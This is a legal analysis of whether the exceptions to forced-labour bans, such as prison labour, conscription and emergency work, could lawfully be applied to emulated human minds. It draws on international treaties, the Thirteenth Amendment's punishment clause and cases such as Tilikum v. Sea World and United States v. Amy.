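# Prison labour, conscription and emergency work: could exceptions to forced-labour bans be used on emulated people?

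## What is an emulated worker, and what do forced-labour bans leave out?

Forced labour is work that someone makes a person do by threatening a penalty. The International Labour Organisation (ILO), the body that sets world labour standards, adopted a treaty against it in 1930, and the main human rights treaties written after the Second World War repeated the ban. The United States had already outlawed slavery and involuntary servitude in its constitution in 1865. All of these bans have exceptions, which are kinds of compelled work they do not cover. A state can join all the treaties and still make prisoners work, call up conscripts and order villagers to fight a forest fire.

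Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind as software, using a detailed model of one particular brain. The resulting mind would be an emulation, or emulated person. If the technology ever works, operators will be able to duplicate, speed up or switch off emulated workers, and a government short of soldiers or engineers might want to compel them to work under the existing exceptions to forced-labour bans. Could it lawfully do so, even with thousands of copies of the same person? No human emulation exists and no court has ruled on one, so any answer depends on interpreting texts whose drafters had only biological people in mind.

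### Scan, model, run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how researchers would emulate a brain. They record the activity of neurons in a living brain to learn how they behave. After death, they preserve the brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice under a microscope and trace each nerve fibre from one slice to the next. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neuron connects to which. They then write a computer model in which every neuron follows a set of equations, and use the recordings to set the numbers in those equations. Finally, they run the model with a real or simulated body attached so that it can see and move.

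Mapping the wiring destroys the brain, so a state that wanted to emulate a living prisoner by these methods would have to kill him first. More likely subjects are people who arranged to be scanned after death, and copies of emulations already running.

The same researchers distinguish emulation from simulation, and that distinction determines whom this report concerns. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that it was gone. A chatbot that imitates a dead soldier's letters is a simulation, however good the imitation.

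Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, nobody had recorded the whole brain of any animal neuron by neuron, and emulation work on mice and humans was still at the proof-of-concept stage. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the largest brain map to date, of a male fruit fly, in *A connectomics milestone*. When hobbyists connected the map to video games, Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", because the map counts the connections between neurons but omits much else, including their exact strength. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that emulation is three to eight years away for a fly or a small fish and "likely a few decades" away for a human.

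### What an operator could do to a running mind

Three properties set an emulated worker apart from every worker that labour law has dealt with so far.

An operator could copy an emulated worker. A copy is a separately running emulation made from the same scan or saved state as another. Branching is the moment when one person's history continues in two or more copies. The copies share a past up to that moment, but afterwards each has its own experiences, tiredness and complaints, so an operator who makes ten copies work under threat is threatening ten separate minds.

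Emulations would appeal to employers as a source of cheap labour, which is how Bradley and Saad (2025) describe such systems in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They point out that an emulation would take vastly more computing power to develop than to deploy, so its makers could sell its services at scale.

Running even one emulated person would take a lot of computer memory, though. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron in fairly simple models of a mouse brain. At that rate, a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which is the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest chips they mention (288 gigabytes each). The real figure could be much higher, because a faithful emulation may need far more detail per neuron. The Allen Institute speaks of an entire data centre for one human brain. Storing a million copies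 may therefore become easy long before running a million does, and people who worry about armies of copies are assuming that hardware will get much cheaper, as it usually has.

An operator could also change the speed at which an emulation runs. If it runs at *k* times the speed of a biological brain, then *t* calendar years are *k* × *t* years of subjective time, which is time as the emulated person experiences it. At a thousandfold speed, a five-year prison sentence would last five thousand subjective years.

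Labour law sets limits in calendar days. Convention No. 29, the ILO's 1930 treaty, at first allowed some forced labour during a transitional period, for up to sixty days in any twelve months. A 2014 protocol deletes the transitional rules. Sixty days was a meaningful limit for a road worker in 1930, but an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience it as about 164 years. The first human emulations might well run slower than biological humans, however, because even simplified models of mammal-sized brains strain present computers when run in real time, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At half speed, a five-year sentence would feel like two and a half years.

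Finally, an operator could save a mind, restart it from the saved state, or delete it. No human employer has ever had this power. Bradley and Saad illustrate its uses with an invented story about an emulation called Emma. Emma's makers find that she does bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation, so they keep returning her to suitable states. They roll her back when she would otherwise sleep or grow old, and they erase her memory regularly, in part so that she has no chance to form subversive plans. For hard problems, they let her create copies that exist only long enough to solve one piece and report the answer. One stage of her testing takes about ten million subjective years but just under two calendar years. When she goes on sale, the makers prepare special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

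Emma's story is fiction, and Bradley and Saad do not offer it as a prediction of how a typical emulation would fare. Emma is also an average of thousands of volunteers' brains, so the law on convicts and conscripts fits her less well than it would fit an emulation of one particular man with a criminal record or a draft number. The story is still useful because everything that happens to her follows from treating a mind as a file, and an operator who had the emulation could do most of it without any further invention.

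### The definition of forced labour and its exceptions

The standard legal definition comes from Article 2 of the International Labour Organisation's *Convention concerning forced or compulsory labour* (1930), also known as Convention No. 29. It defines forced or compulsory labour as "all work or service" that someone exacts from any person "under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person "has not offered himself voluntarily". Work must meet both conditions to count as forced labour.

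If an operator tells an emulation to work or be deleted, that is a menace of a penalty on any ordinary reading, and a threat to pause it or cut its memory should count too.

It is harder to judge whether an emulated worker has offered herself voluntarily. Suppose an emulated woman, just back from a holiday, agrees to a week of data entry. Her operator saves her at that moment and restarts her from the saved copy four hundred times. She is willing every time, and she cannot tell the last restart from the first. The better argument is that she agreed to one week, and that the operator keeps reusing her agreement, having picked a moment when she was sure to give it. One could reply that she sincerely offers herself each time, and the wording of the 1930 convention does not settle the point.

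Article 2 then lists five kinds of work that the term "shall not include". Two later treaties have their own lists: the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950 and the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has one exception, the punishment clause.

| Kind of work | Convention No. 29, Article 2(2) | ICCPR, Article 8(3) | ECHR, Article 4(3) | Thirteenth Amendment |
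|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military service | (a) Work under compulsory service laws, if "of a purely military character" | (c)(ii) "Any service of a military character", and national service that the law requires of conscientious objectors | (b) "any service of a military character", and the service that objectors do instead | No words |
| Civic duties | (b) "normal civic obligations of the citizens of a fully self-governing country" | (c)(iv) "normal civil obligations" | (d) "normal civic obligations" | No words |
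| Work by convicts and detainees | (c) Work that follows from "a conviction in a court of law", under public supervision and control, with no hiring out to private parties | (b) Hard labour under a competent court's sentence; (c)(i) work "normally required" of people in detention under a court order, or on conditional release from it | (a) Work "in the ordinary course of detention", or during conditional release | "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted" |
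| Emergencies | (d) War, "a calamity or threatened calamity", and anything endangering the existence or well-being of the population | (c)(iii) "emergency or calamity threatening the life or well-being of the community" | (c) The same words as the ICCPR | No words |
| Small local services | (e) "minor communal services" in the community's direct interest, after consultation | No separate words | No separate words | No words |

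The treaties' exceptions differ in ways that would matter to a lawyer representing an emulation. Convention No. 29 exempts conscript labour only if it is purely military, and convict labour only if the state does not hand the convict over to private parties. The texts of the other two treaties contain neither limit. The Convention's emergency exception lists examples from famine to insect pests, and also covers "any circumstance" that would endanger the population.

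The treaties mostly define the exempt work as something other than forced labour. If they had instead said that forced labour is sometimes justified, a court could ask whether it was justified in a particular case. As written, a conscript who falls within the military exception has no forced-labour claim for a judge to weigh, though he may keep other rights. An emulated worker's forced-labour claim would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the work fits the description of an exempt category.

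### Forced labour, servitude and slavery

Human rights law forbids forced labour, servitude and slavery. Forced labour is the mildest of the three and concerns the work itself. Servitude falls short of ownership, but the victim is compelled to provide services and has no real way to change or leave the situation. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery, the most severe of the three, as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership".

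In *Siliadin v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a girl from Togo who had worked unpaid for years in a Paris household, about fifteen hours a day, seven days a week. The court found that she had been subjected to forced labour and servitude, but not slavery, because the couple who kept her had not exercised a genuine right of legal ownership over her.

In the ICCPR and the ECHR, the exceptions apply only to the ban on forced labour. The bans on slavery and servitude are in separate paragraphs and have no exceptions. During a public emergency, a state can formally suspend some treaty duties, which is called derogation. Both treaties allow this for the ban on forced labour but not for the bans on slavery and servitude. Convention No. 29 has no slavery clause, so its exceptions cannot weaken slavery bans found elsewhere.

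Neither treaty lets a state hold anyone as a slave for any reason, and for emulations this may be the treaties' most important feature. A state might have a valid exception for the work and still have no authority for how it treats the worker. Copying a mind because its output is useful, lending the copies to another ministry and deleting them when the project ends all look like things an owner does with property. If a court found that this amounted to slavery, the conviction or call-up notice would be no defence.

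Physical control alone can't make an emulation a slave. Someone has to run the hardware it lives on, so every emulation would then be a slave to its hosting company. A prison governor also has nearly total physical control over inmates without owning them. This argument works for hosting, but it works much less well when an operator copies or deletes emulations for its own purposes, because no prison governor may breed inmates or kill them when their work is done. It is unclear exactly where a court would draw the line.

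The Thirteenth Amendment provides that "Neither slavery nor involuntary servitude" shall exist in the United States, and it places the exception for punishment of crime directly after those words. Read naturally, the exception covers both, so the text would permit even slavery as a punishment. The official commentary on the Constitution summarises the provision the same way in its chapter *Thirteenth Amendment*.

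The exception can also be read more narrowly. The same commentary describes it as a power to compel a convict to perform labour, which is much less than a power to own him. It also quotes *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a state may impose "involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime" and did not mention slavery. But that sentence was an aside in a case about debt, and it does not hold that slavery is excluded. The grammar supports the broad reading. An emulated convict in the United States would therefore lack the clear textual protection that the treaties provide, at least under this Amendment.

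### Soldiers and emergencies in the American text

The Thirteenth Amendment seems to protect workers better than the treaties do against conscription and compulsory emergency work. The treaties list both as exceptions to their bans on forced labour, while the only exception the Amendment lists is punishment for crime. Read literally, it would bar the United States from drafting anyone.

The Supreme Court has recognised exceptions to the Thirteenth Amendment that are not in its text, which the *Thirteenth Amendment* commentary calls "historical exceptions". In *Butler v. Perry* (1916) the Court upheld a state law that made men work on the roads, and in 1918 it upheld the wartime draft. The commentary lists jury service as another likely exception. On this view, these are all duties that citizens owe to the government, and the Amendment was never meant to abolish them.

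The gap between the American and international rules on conscription is narrower than it appears in the table, and in one respect the American rules are looser. A treaty exception has specific wording, such as "purely military", that a lawyer can hold a state to. The American doctrine rests on a general idea of public duty, and the Court ended its list of examples in *Butler* with "etc." A government that wanted emulated labour in a crisis could try to fit it under that "etc." Its opponents would answer that the commentary itself describes the exceptions as historical and limited, and that nobody has ever owed the state a thousand simultaneous copies of himself. Both arguments are respectable. Vague doctrines like this one tend to be settled by the first hard case, which is worrying if that case arises during a war.

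The Amendment applies directly to private individuals as well as governments, whereas the treaties place their duties on states. If the Amendment protects emulations, a company that forced them to work could therefore violate it.

### Why the exceptions matter most if the law protects emulations

This report assumes that an emulation has the capacities of a human mind, and thinks, remembers, wants things and suffers as the scanned person would. Nobody has shown this. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey, and Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considered the moral status even of emulated animals uncertain. But without the assumption there is little to discuss, because making an emulation work would be no more troubling than running any other software if it had no inner experience.

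An emulation could have a mind without having any legal rights, because whether the law would count it as a person is a separate question. If the law treated it as property, its owner could make it work without a conviction, draft law or emergency, just as a farmer can use a tractor. The exceptions to the forced-labour ban would be irrelevant because the ban itself would not apply.

If the law protected emulations exactly as it protects everyone else, private firms could no longer compel them to work, and most of what happens to Emma would be illegal. The exceptions would then be the main lawful route left to compelled labour, and the state would control them, since it writes the criminal code, passes the draft law and declares the emergency. People who campaign for the rights of emulations would have won a great deal but would still need to watch how governments use the exceptions. Governments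 might also convict or conscript emulations as persons while denying that they are persons enough to complain.

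## Can a state convict or draft an emulation and still deny it is a person?

The punishment clause applies to a "party" whom a court has "duly convicted", so a government cannot use it on a piece of equipment. To use it on an emulation, the government would first have to charge the emulation, try it and find it guilty. A draft similarly calls up a particular individual, who owes service and faces punishment for refusing it. In both cases the state treats the emulation as somebody with legal duties, which is a large part of what lawyers mean by a person.

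If an emulation is not a person, the state needs no exception to the ban on forced labour and can buy the emulation or requisition it from its owner, as it would a lorry. So a state that wants to compel emulations seems to face a dilemma. It can either use the exceptions and admit that emulations are persons, with whatever rights persons keep in prison or in the army, or deny that they are persons and give up talking about crime and duty. A government might well prefer a worker whom it can punish and who has no standing to complain, but it can't have one if the dilemma holds.

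### Five orcas and the punishment clause

The nearest thing to a test case is a lawsuit that People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals and five individuals filed against Sea World in October 2011 on behalf of five wild-caught orcas. They asked the court to declare that Sea World was holding the orcas in slavery and involuntary servitude, in violation of the Thirteenth Amendment.

In *Tilikum v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment* (2012), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the orcas' case. Judge Jeffrey Miller gave several reasons for thinking that the Thirteenth Amendment covers only persons. An 1864 dictionary defined slavery as the subjection of one person to another's will, and Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation freed "persons held as slaves". Miller also thought the Amendment's exception for punishing convicts supported this reading, because "only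 persons are subject to criminal convictions".

This reasoning defeated the orcas' claim, but it looks promising for an emulation. An emulated adult can understand a charge, instruct a lawyer and enter a plea. If the Amendment protects the kind of being that courts can convict, a state that convicts an emulation shows that the Amendment protects it.

The judge held that anyone the Amendment protects must be capable of being a convict. The emulation's lawyer needs the converse, that anyone who can be a convict is protected, and that doesn't follow. The judge's own claim is also doubtful. *A Slave by Any Other Name* (2013), a law journal article that takes the orcas' side, points out that the law generally exempts young children from criminal punishment but still forbids anyone to buy or sell them. It adds that medieval courts prosecuted animals.

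A better argument from the clause is that an exception is needed only where the rule would otherwise apply. A state that cites an emulation's conviction to justify forcing it to work is therefore relying on an exception it would not need if the Amendment did not cover emulations. But government lawyers can easily answer this by arguing that the Amendment does not cover software and that, even if it does, the conviction permits the labour. Courts routinely hear such arguments in the alternative.

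### What "involuntary" meant in 1873

Judge Miller also relied on a passage in the US Supreme Court's *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), the first case in which that court interpreted the Amendment. Louisiana had given one company a monopoly over slaughterhouses, and its opponents argued that the monopoly created an involuntary servitude. They could argue this because in property law a servitude is a burden on land, such as a neighbour's right of way. The Court replied that the Amendment concerned "personal servitude". It took the word "involuntary" as proof, since it "can only apply to human beings", and added that the exception for punishment "gives an idea of the class of servitude that is meant".

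The Court was therefore contrasting human beings with land and buildings. *A Slave by Any Other Name* stresses that nobody had asked it about animals, and nobody had asked it about minds running on computers either. Work is involuntary when someone overrides the worker's will, and in 1873 every worker with a human will also had a human body. An emulation that thinks and feels as the scanned person did has a will in the same sense.

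A few pages later the US Supreme Court wrote that the Amendment forbids any other kind of slavery, "now or hereafter", although Congress had been thinking only of the enslavement of black Americans. An emulation's lawyer would quote this. The opposing lawyer would reply that the Court's examples were Mexican peonage and Chinese coolie labour, so it was extending protection to more human beings, not to a new kind of being.

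Judge Miller wrote that ideas such as "due process" change with society, but he thought the Amendment could not, because its only target is slavery, a "uniquely human" activity. *A Slave by Any Other Name* answers with an example. Suppose a law of 1865 gives the largest state the largest share of a beer tax, and every legislator assumes that state is Ohio. If New Jersey has become the largest state by 2013, it gets that share, even though the law's meaning hasn't changed. In the same way, "slavery" can still mean owning a person even as more kinds of beings count as persons. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which beings now count.

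The Amendment's text is less restrictive than the judge suggested. According to a commentary from Marquette University Law School, it prohibits a practice and, unlike many other constitutional guarantees, does not mention persons or citizens. The only word in its first section that refers to an individual is "party", which appears in the exception.

### Persons who are not human

The ruling says the Amendment protects "only human beings, or persons", as if the two terms meant the same thing, but in law they don't. Corporations are legal persons, and American courts convict them of crimes, having overcome the conceptual objections that *Corporations Under Criminal Law* (2022) examines. So the claim that "only persons are subject to criminal convictions" is true only if "persons" includes corporations, in which case a conviction doesn't show that the defendant is human.

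Corporations are also a problem for the dilemma, because shareholders own them and prosecutors can convict them, and nobody regards this as a contradiction. A government could try to put emulations in the same category. The obvious reply is that an emulation would suffer from being owned and a corporation does not. That is a strong moral reason to treat the two differently, but it depends on the emulation's capacity to suffer, and the fact that a state has convicted it adds little.

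Whether an emulation counts as human is a separate question. A judge could read "human" as a living member of the species, which would exclude emulations, or as a being with a human mind and a human past, which would include them. *Tilikum* doesn't help decide between these readings, because an orca fails both tests. Some American legislatures have denied personhood to artificial entities by statute, and courts applying those statutes would also have to decide whether a copied human mind is artificial.

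### From bearing a duty to claiming a right

Martin's *Three Prong Bundle Theory* treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties and proposes a test that links them, which courts could apply to both large language models and "uploaded humans". To hold a right, a mind must be able to understand it, exercise it of its own accord, and bear the duties that come with it. Courts must also be able to impose consequences when the mind breaks those duties. Otherwise there is what Martin calls an "Enforcement Gap", in which some persons have rights but cannot be held accountable.

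For the Thirteenth Amendment, the right is freedom from slavery and involuntary servitude, and the matching duty is to work if a court orders it as punishment for a crime. An emulation of an ordinary adult easily meets the first two conditions, since she probably knew what a prison sentence was before she was scanned. Whether she meets the enforcement condition depends on where she runs. A court can enforce its order if she runs on a server in Ohio, but it may struggle if her operator can restart her abroad from a saved state.

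Martin's argument is appealing, but its legal support is weaker. He draws on New York decisions in which judges linked legal personhood to the capacity for duties, but those judges were rejecting claims brought for a chimpanzee and an elephant. As in *Tilikum*, an animal's inability to bear duties counted against it. The judges did not hold that a mind that can bear duties must have rights. Martin also concedes that infants may have rights without duties, so the bundle of rights and duties is only a rule of thumb.

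One of the New York rulings does contain a principle that an emulation could use. It describes society as extending rights in exchange for its members' agreement to submit to social responsibilities. If a state demands obedience from an emulation and punishes disobedience, fairness suggests that it should extend rights in return.

### Amy's case

In 1859 a lawyer put much the same argument to a federal court and lost. He was acting for a slaveholder.

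Prosecutors charged Amy, an enslaved woman in Patrick County, Virginia, with stealing a letter from the mail, under an act of Congress that punished "any person" who did so with two to ten years in prison. A jury convicted her. In *United States v. Amy*, John Howard, the lawyer for her owner, Samuel Hairston, asked for a new trial. Howard argued that a slave had no legal rights and therefore no legal responsibilities, so Amy could not be a "person" within the act. He said Congress would have to emancipate her before it could make her answer as a citizen does. He proposed that Virginia instead whip her and send her "about her business", because a federal prison would deprive Hairston of her labour for years. The district attorney replied that looking at Amy was the best proof that she was a person.

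Chief Justice Roger Taney, who had written the *Dred Scott* decision denying citizenship to black Americans, ruled against Howard. He wrote that a slave had a "twofold character": "He is a person, and also property." The owner had rights over the slave as property, but the slave, as a person, had to obey the law and could face punishment like anyone else. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)*, the result was that enslaved people had the obligations and slaveholders had the rights.

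Taney also had a practical reason. If the act did not cover slaves, a thief could train one to rob the post office, and the slave could not testify against him. A modern government would have the same worry about owners using emulations to commit fraud. It might therefore make emulations criminally liable long before it gave them any rights.

This combination was not unique to Virginia. Kurki argues in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* (2017) that the division between persons and things is less fundamental than lawyers assume. The Roman jurist Gaius mentioned slaves under both headings, and the strict separation came many centuries later. Some people, such as outlaws, fell into neither category because the law neither protected them nor treated them as property. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* similarly distinguishes "onerous legal personhood", which concerns liability,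 from fundamental protections. A legislature could impose that liability on emulations without granting them the protections.

The dilemma does not guarantee an emulation any protection, because courts have convicted people whom the law treated as property. It is still a serious argument about morality and about how to read the Thirteenth Amendment. Taney's ruling rested on a Constitution that protected slavery, and the Amendment abolished the status he described, that of a person whom the state could punish and a master could own. A state that convicted an emulation as "any person" and left it in someone's ownership would recreate that status. Judges who cared about the Amendment's purpose ought to find this troubling, but they could still avoid the dilemma by ruling that an emulation, like a corporation, is a person only for some purposes.

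The ICCPR is a more direct obstacle to convicting or drafting an emulation while denying that it is a person. Article 16 gives everyone the right to recognition everywhere "as a person before the law", but a court would first have to accept that "everyone" includes emulations.

### Requisition

If a government in the United States consistently treated emulations as property, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay just compensation when it took one for public use. Taney explained that when the army pressed a slave into service as a labourer or teamster, the government dealt with him "as property only" and had to pay his master. Howard had argued that the master should receive the value of the slave's services for the period, or the slave's full value if he died or never came back.

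A state could requisition emulations by the same steps. A defence ministry serves an order on a hosting company, takes over the machines and saved files, and runs an emulated engineer for six months, paying the company a fair rent. If it deletes her by mistake, it owes the company the cost of replacing her, which may be close to nothing if there is a backup. The ministry might not need the company's consent to copy her either. Under federal law, if the government copies a work without permission, the copyright owner can generally sue for money but cannot stop the copying.

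For the engineer, requisition would be very different from conscription. A conscript receives the call-up notice himself, can contest it or claim a conscientious objection, and is paid. With a requisition, the company that owns her gets the notice, the hearing and the money. A conscript who refuses orders can defend himself before a court martial, while a machine that stops working is sent for repair, which for an emulation could mean editing her or restoring her to a more obedient state. A conscript also goes home when his service ends, whereas she would be returned to the company.

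João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin, in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), describe how a person might become property by accepting a contract. They analyse *Upload*, a television comedy in which dying customers accept a company's terms of service and wake up as software that the company controls. They argue that without legal personhood, such uploads could be forced to do endless intellectual labour under threat of deletion, with no legal recourse. They also say that nobody expects the technology soon.

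Having to pay compensation somewhat restrains a government, because it must decide whether an emulation's work is worth the price. That restraint disappears if the state already owns the emulation, and it may disappear if the state prosecutes. Taney held that imprisoning Amy was not a taking of property, so the Constitution did not require the government to compensate Hairston. Howard had objected that the government could profit from a slave's hard labour in prison just as it could from pressing him into service. Under Taney's rule, a government would have to pay for an emulation's work if it took the emulation as property, but could get the work free by convicting the emulation of a crime.

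## What does the Thirteenth Amendment allow as punishment for crime?

Taney's ruling in Amy's case let the government take a convict's labour without paying anyone for it. Six years later the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, but its punishment clause let the government keep that power over anyone "duly convicted" of a crime.

American courts have mostly read the punishment clause to mean that convicts lose the Amendment's protection against forced work. The legal scholar James Gray Pope argues that the Republicans who passed the Amendment intended a narrower exception, under which a state could make prisoners work to punish them but not to make money. An emulated prisoner who could write software for paying customers might earn a state a lot of money, but on Pope's reading the state could not force him to work for that purpose.

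### From Jefferson's draft to the northern prisons

*For the Punishment of Crime* (Woodward-Burns, 2025) traces the wording of the amendment's punishment exception to Thomas Jefferson, who used similar language in 1784, eighty years before Congress took up the amendment. Jefferson proposed to ban slavery and involuntary servitude in the western territories after 1800, except as a punishment for people "duly convicted to have been personally guilty". Congress did not accept his ban, but in 1787 it passed a similar one, proposed by Nathan Dane of Massachusetts, as part of the Northwest Ordinance, the law that organised the land north of the Ohio River. Dane's version dropped the words about personal guilt.

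Scholars disagree about whether the exception was meant to allow the enslavement of convicts or only their forced labour. Howe (2009), in *Slavery as Punishment*, notes that Jefferson admired the Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria and copied twenty-six passages of his work into a notebook. Beccaria wanted to replace the death penalty with perpetual slavery, because he thought the sight of a man in chains would frighten onlookers more than an execution. Howe infers that Jefferson accepted slavery as a deterrent. Woodward-Burns thinks people at the time understood the Ordinance to allow only forced labour, and he cites a 1796 reprint that summed up the provision as "No slavery is permitted". Neither piece of evidence is very strong, because Jefferson may have copied passages he disagreed with, and the reprint's summary may have left out the exception.

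As settlers in the territory formed states, they copied the exception into their constitutions. Ohio did so in 1802, and by the Civil War fifteen state constitutions had included it. States also used the exception. Ohio's legislature authorised hard labour as a punishment in 1815, and prisoners built the Ohio Canal and made shoes, barrels and guns for sale. In 1835 the penitentiary began hiring prisoners out to private businesses. It was soon making a profit, and in 1839 its directors endorsed longer sentences to get more labour and profit. Indiana leased its whole prison to contractors from 1824.

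Woodward-Burns argues that these convicts, most of them white, were not slaves, because nobody could sell them as chattels, hold them to labour for life merely for having been convicted, or claim their children. *Slavery, the 13th Amendment, and Mass Incarceration*, an essay from the African American Intellectual History Society, claims that officials in Maryland, Ohio, Illinois and Indiana were auctioning Black prisoners as slaves up to the eve of the Civil War. If so, the distinction between convicts and slaves protected white convicts much better than Black ones.

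### The Senate debate of 1864

Congress could have chosen clearer wording. In December 1863 Representative James Ashley of Ohio proposed an amendment that banned slavery outright and added that "involuntary servitude shall be permitted only as a punishment for crime". Iowa and Kansas already had similar provisions. Ashley's draft would have let states make convicts work but not enslave anyone. The Senate Judiciary Committee, under Lyman Trumbull of Illinois, adapted the Northwest Ordinance instead. Howe notes that no record of the committee's deliberations survives.

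Familiar wording explains the Thirteenth Amendment's punishment exception better than a wish to preserve slavery does. The phrase came from the Northwest Ordinance, and Senator Jacob Howard of Michigan called it "perfectly well understood both by the public and by judicial tribunals". He also said that it was dear to the people of the old Northwest, whose states would have to ratify the Amendment. Goodwin (2022), in *The Thirteenth Amendment's Punishment Clause*, instead attributes the exception to senators from slaveholding states who wanted slavery to continue after the war. She points out that John Brooks Henderson of Missouri, who helped write it, owned slaves. Henderson did suggest using the Ordinance, but he also told the Senate that he did not "desire the perpetuation of slavery" (speech reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Congressional Debate on the Thirteenth Amendment*).

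Charles Sumner of Massachusetts, a leading abolitionist, warned the Senate on 8 April 1864 that the Ordinance's wording implied that "men may be enslaved as a punishment of crimes". The version of the speech in his collected works, *Charles Sumner* (1900), includes an example from colonial Massachusetts, where a court had ordered that William Andrews be whipped and handed over as a slave. Sumner did not believe that anyone in 1864 intended to allow such sentences, but he wanted the text to forbid slavery "positively and without exception", and he thought nobody could confuse slavery with imprisonment. His alternative would have declared all persons "equal before the law, so that no person can hold another as a slave".

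Sumner's colleagues worried more about equality than about prisons. Howard objected that a wife might claim to be her husband's equal. According to Gillman and colleagues, other moderates thought Congress could guarantee equality anyway, or preferred to leave the matter vague. Nobody answered Sumner's point about convicts. The Senate passed the committee's text 38 to 6 the same day, and the House passed it in January 1865.

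### Two readings of the exception

On the prevailing reading, the Thirteenth Amendment does not protect people convicted of a crime, so the state can make them work for any purpose and without pay. According to Pope (2019), in *Mass Incarceration, Convict Leasing, and the Thirteenth Amendment*, the earliest supporters of this reading were former slaveholders and their Democratic allies in Congress, who held that a state could even sell a convict into slavery for life or lease him out for a term. At least one court ordered such a sale. *Slavery Under the Thirteenth Amendment* (2016) quotes a Maryland notice, from a year after ratification, that advertised a Black man named Richard Harris for sale for six months, cash only. According to the notice, he had been convicted of larceny and "sentenced by the court to be sold as a slave".

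Pope's own reading, which he attributes to the Republican majority, gives more weight to the words "as a punishment". On this reading, the state may force a convict to work as punishment, but he keeps the same protection as anyone else against servitude imposed for other ends, such as raising revenue, enriching a private employer or subjugating Black workers.

The best evidence for this is what Republicans said and did just after ratification. Woodward-Burns records that in 1866 Representative John Farnsworth complained that southern states were "reducing these men to slavery again as punishment for crime". Representative John Kasson argued that the law recognised involuntary servitude only when a court had directly sentenced a prisoner to hard labour in the state prison. Within months of ratification, Congress outlawed the early leasing schemes that singled out Black convicts. The House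 then passed a bill against leasing convicts of any race, but the Senate postponed it as Republicans turned to Black voting rights.

That bill was probably H.R. 956, whose text is in the Quill Project, an online archive of constitutional debates. Its preamble stated that the Constitution recognised "no involuntary servitude, except to the law and to the officers of its administration". Anyone who sold a person, or held in servitude someone who had been sold, would have faced up to ten years in prison.

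Howe defends the prevailing reading as a matter of history, though he finds its results abhorrent. Congress did not adopt Ashley's draft, which would have protected convicts from slavery, and nobody contradicted Sumner when he said what the replacement implied. Howe adds that southern states leased out convicts for decades with almost no legal challenge, which he thinks confirms how the public understood the words. Pope answers that Democratic paramilitaries had ended Reconstruction by force, and that states could then shield leasing from challenge. Pope is surely right, since people who are too afraid to sue don't necessarily agree with the law.

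The northern prisons are harder for him to explain. Ohio and Indiana hired out prisoners for profit under almost the same words decades before the Amendment existed, and Howard assured the Senate that everyone knew what those words meant. Senators from the old Northwest had good reason to know that their states' prisons earned money. The House bill is also weaker evidence than it might seem. It never became law, and its penalties were for selling people, so a state that hired prisoners out by the month could have denied that it was selling anyone.

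Pope's defenders could reply that for northern states profit was secondary to punishment, whereas southern courts convicted people in order to have labour to lease. That difference is real, but a judge could identify it only by examining the motives of legislators and sheriffs. On the whole, the record shows that prominent Republicans rejected the sale of convicts into private hands, but it is much less clear that they would have stopped a state prison from running a profitable workshop.

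Armstrong (2012), in *Slavery Revisited in Penal Plantation Labor*, argues that the exception covers only involuntary servitude and not slavery. She relies on a rule of interpretation that a qualifying phrase applies only to the words just before it. The comma before "except" counts against her, because judges often treat such a comma as a sign that the phrase covers the whole list. But her conclusion fits Woodward-Burns's account of how the northern states understood the words. If she is right, a state could make an emulated convict work but could not own him, and so could not sell his file to a software company.

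### What courts have decided

The most notorious statement of the prevailing view comes from *Ruffin v. Commonwealth* (1871), which was not a Thirteenth Amendment case. Virginia had hired out a convict named Woody Ruffin to work on a railroad, and he killed a guard while trying to escape. He claimed a right under the state's bill of rights to a jury from the county where the killing happened. Virginia's highest court replied that the bill of rights was for free men, and that a convict was "for the time being the slave of the State". Later courts abandoned the idea that prisoners have only the rights the state chooses to give them. In *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), the US Supreme Court wrote that no "iron curtain" separates the Constitution from the prisons.

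The Supreme Court has stopped states from using criminal law to keep workers in private jobs. Alonzo Bailey took a fifteen-dollar advance on a year's farm work in Alabama and left after little more than a month. State law treated leaving without repaying as evidence of fraud, so he faced criminal punishment for what was in substance a debt. The Court struck the law down in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). A legislature could not get around that ruling by making it a crime for an emulation to leave its hosting contract and then using the conviction to justify forced labour.

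In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the Supreme Court held that a man convicted of a crime had been subjected to peonage, or forced labour for debt. Ed Rivers owed $15 in fines and $43.75 in costs for petty larceny. A private employer paid for him, and Rivers agreed to work off the debt over nearly ten months. When he stopped working, Alabama convicted him of breaking the agreement and fined him one cent plus $87.05 in costs. Another employer paid this in return for more than fourteen months' work. The Court described such a man as chained to an "ever-turning wheel of servitude". Once the state had accepted the employer's money, Rivers was working for the employer and no longer serving a punishment.

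*Reynolds* gives Pope's view some support, because it shows that some forced labour is unlawful even when it follows a conviction. But the Court also said that states may clearly impose involuntary servitude as a punishment, and it did not consider whether a state may profit from that servitude.

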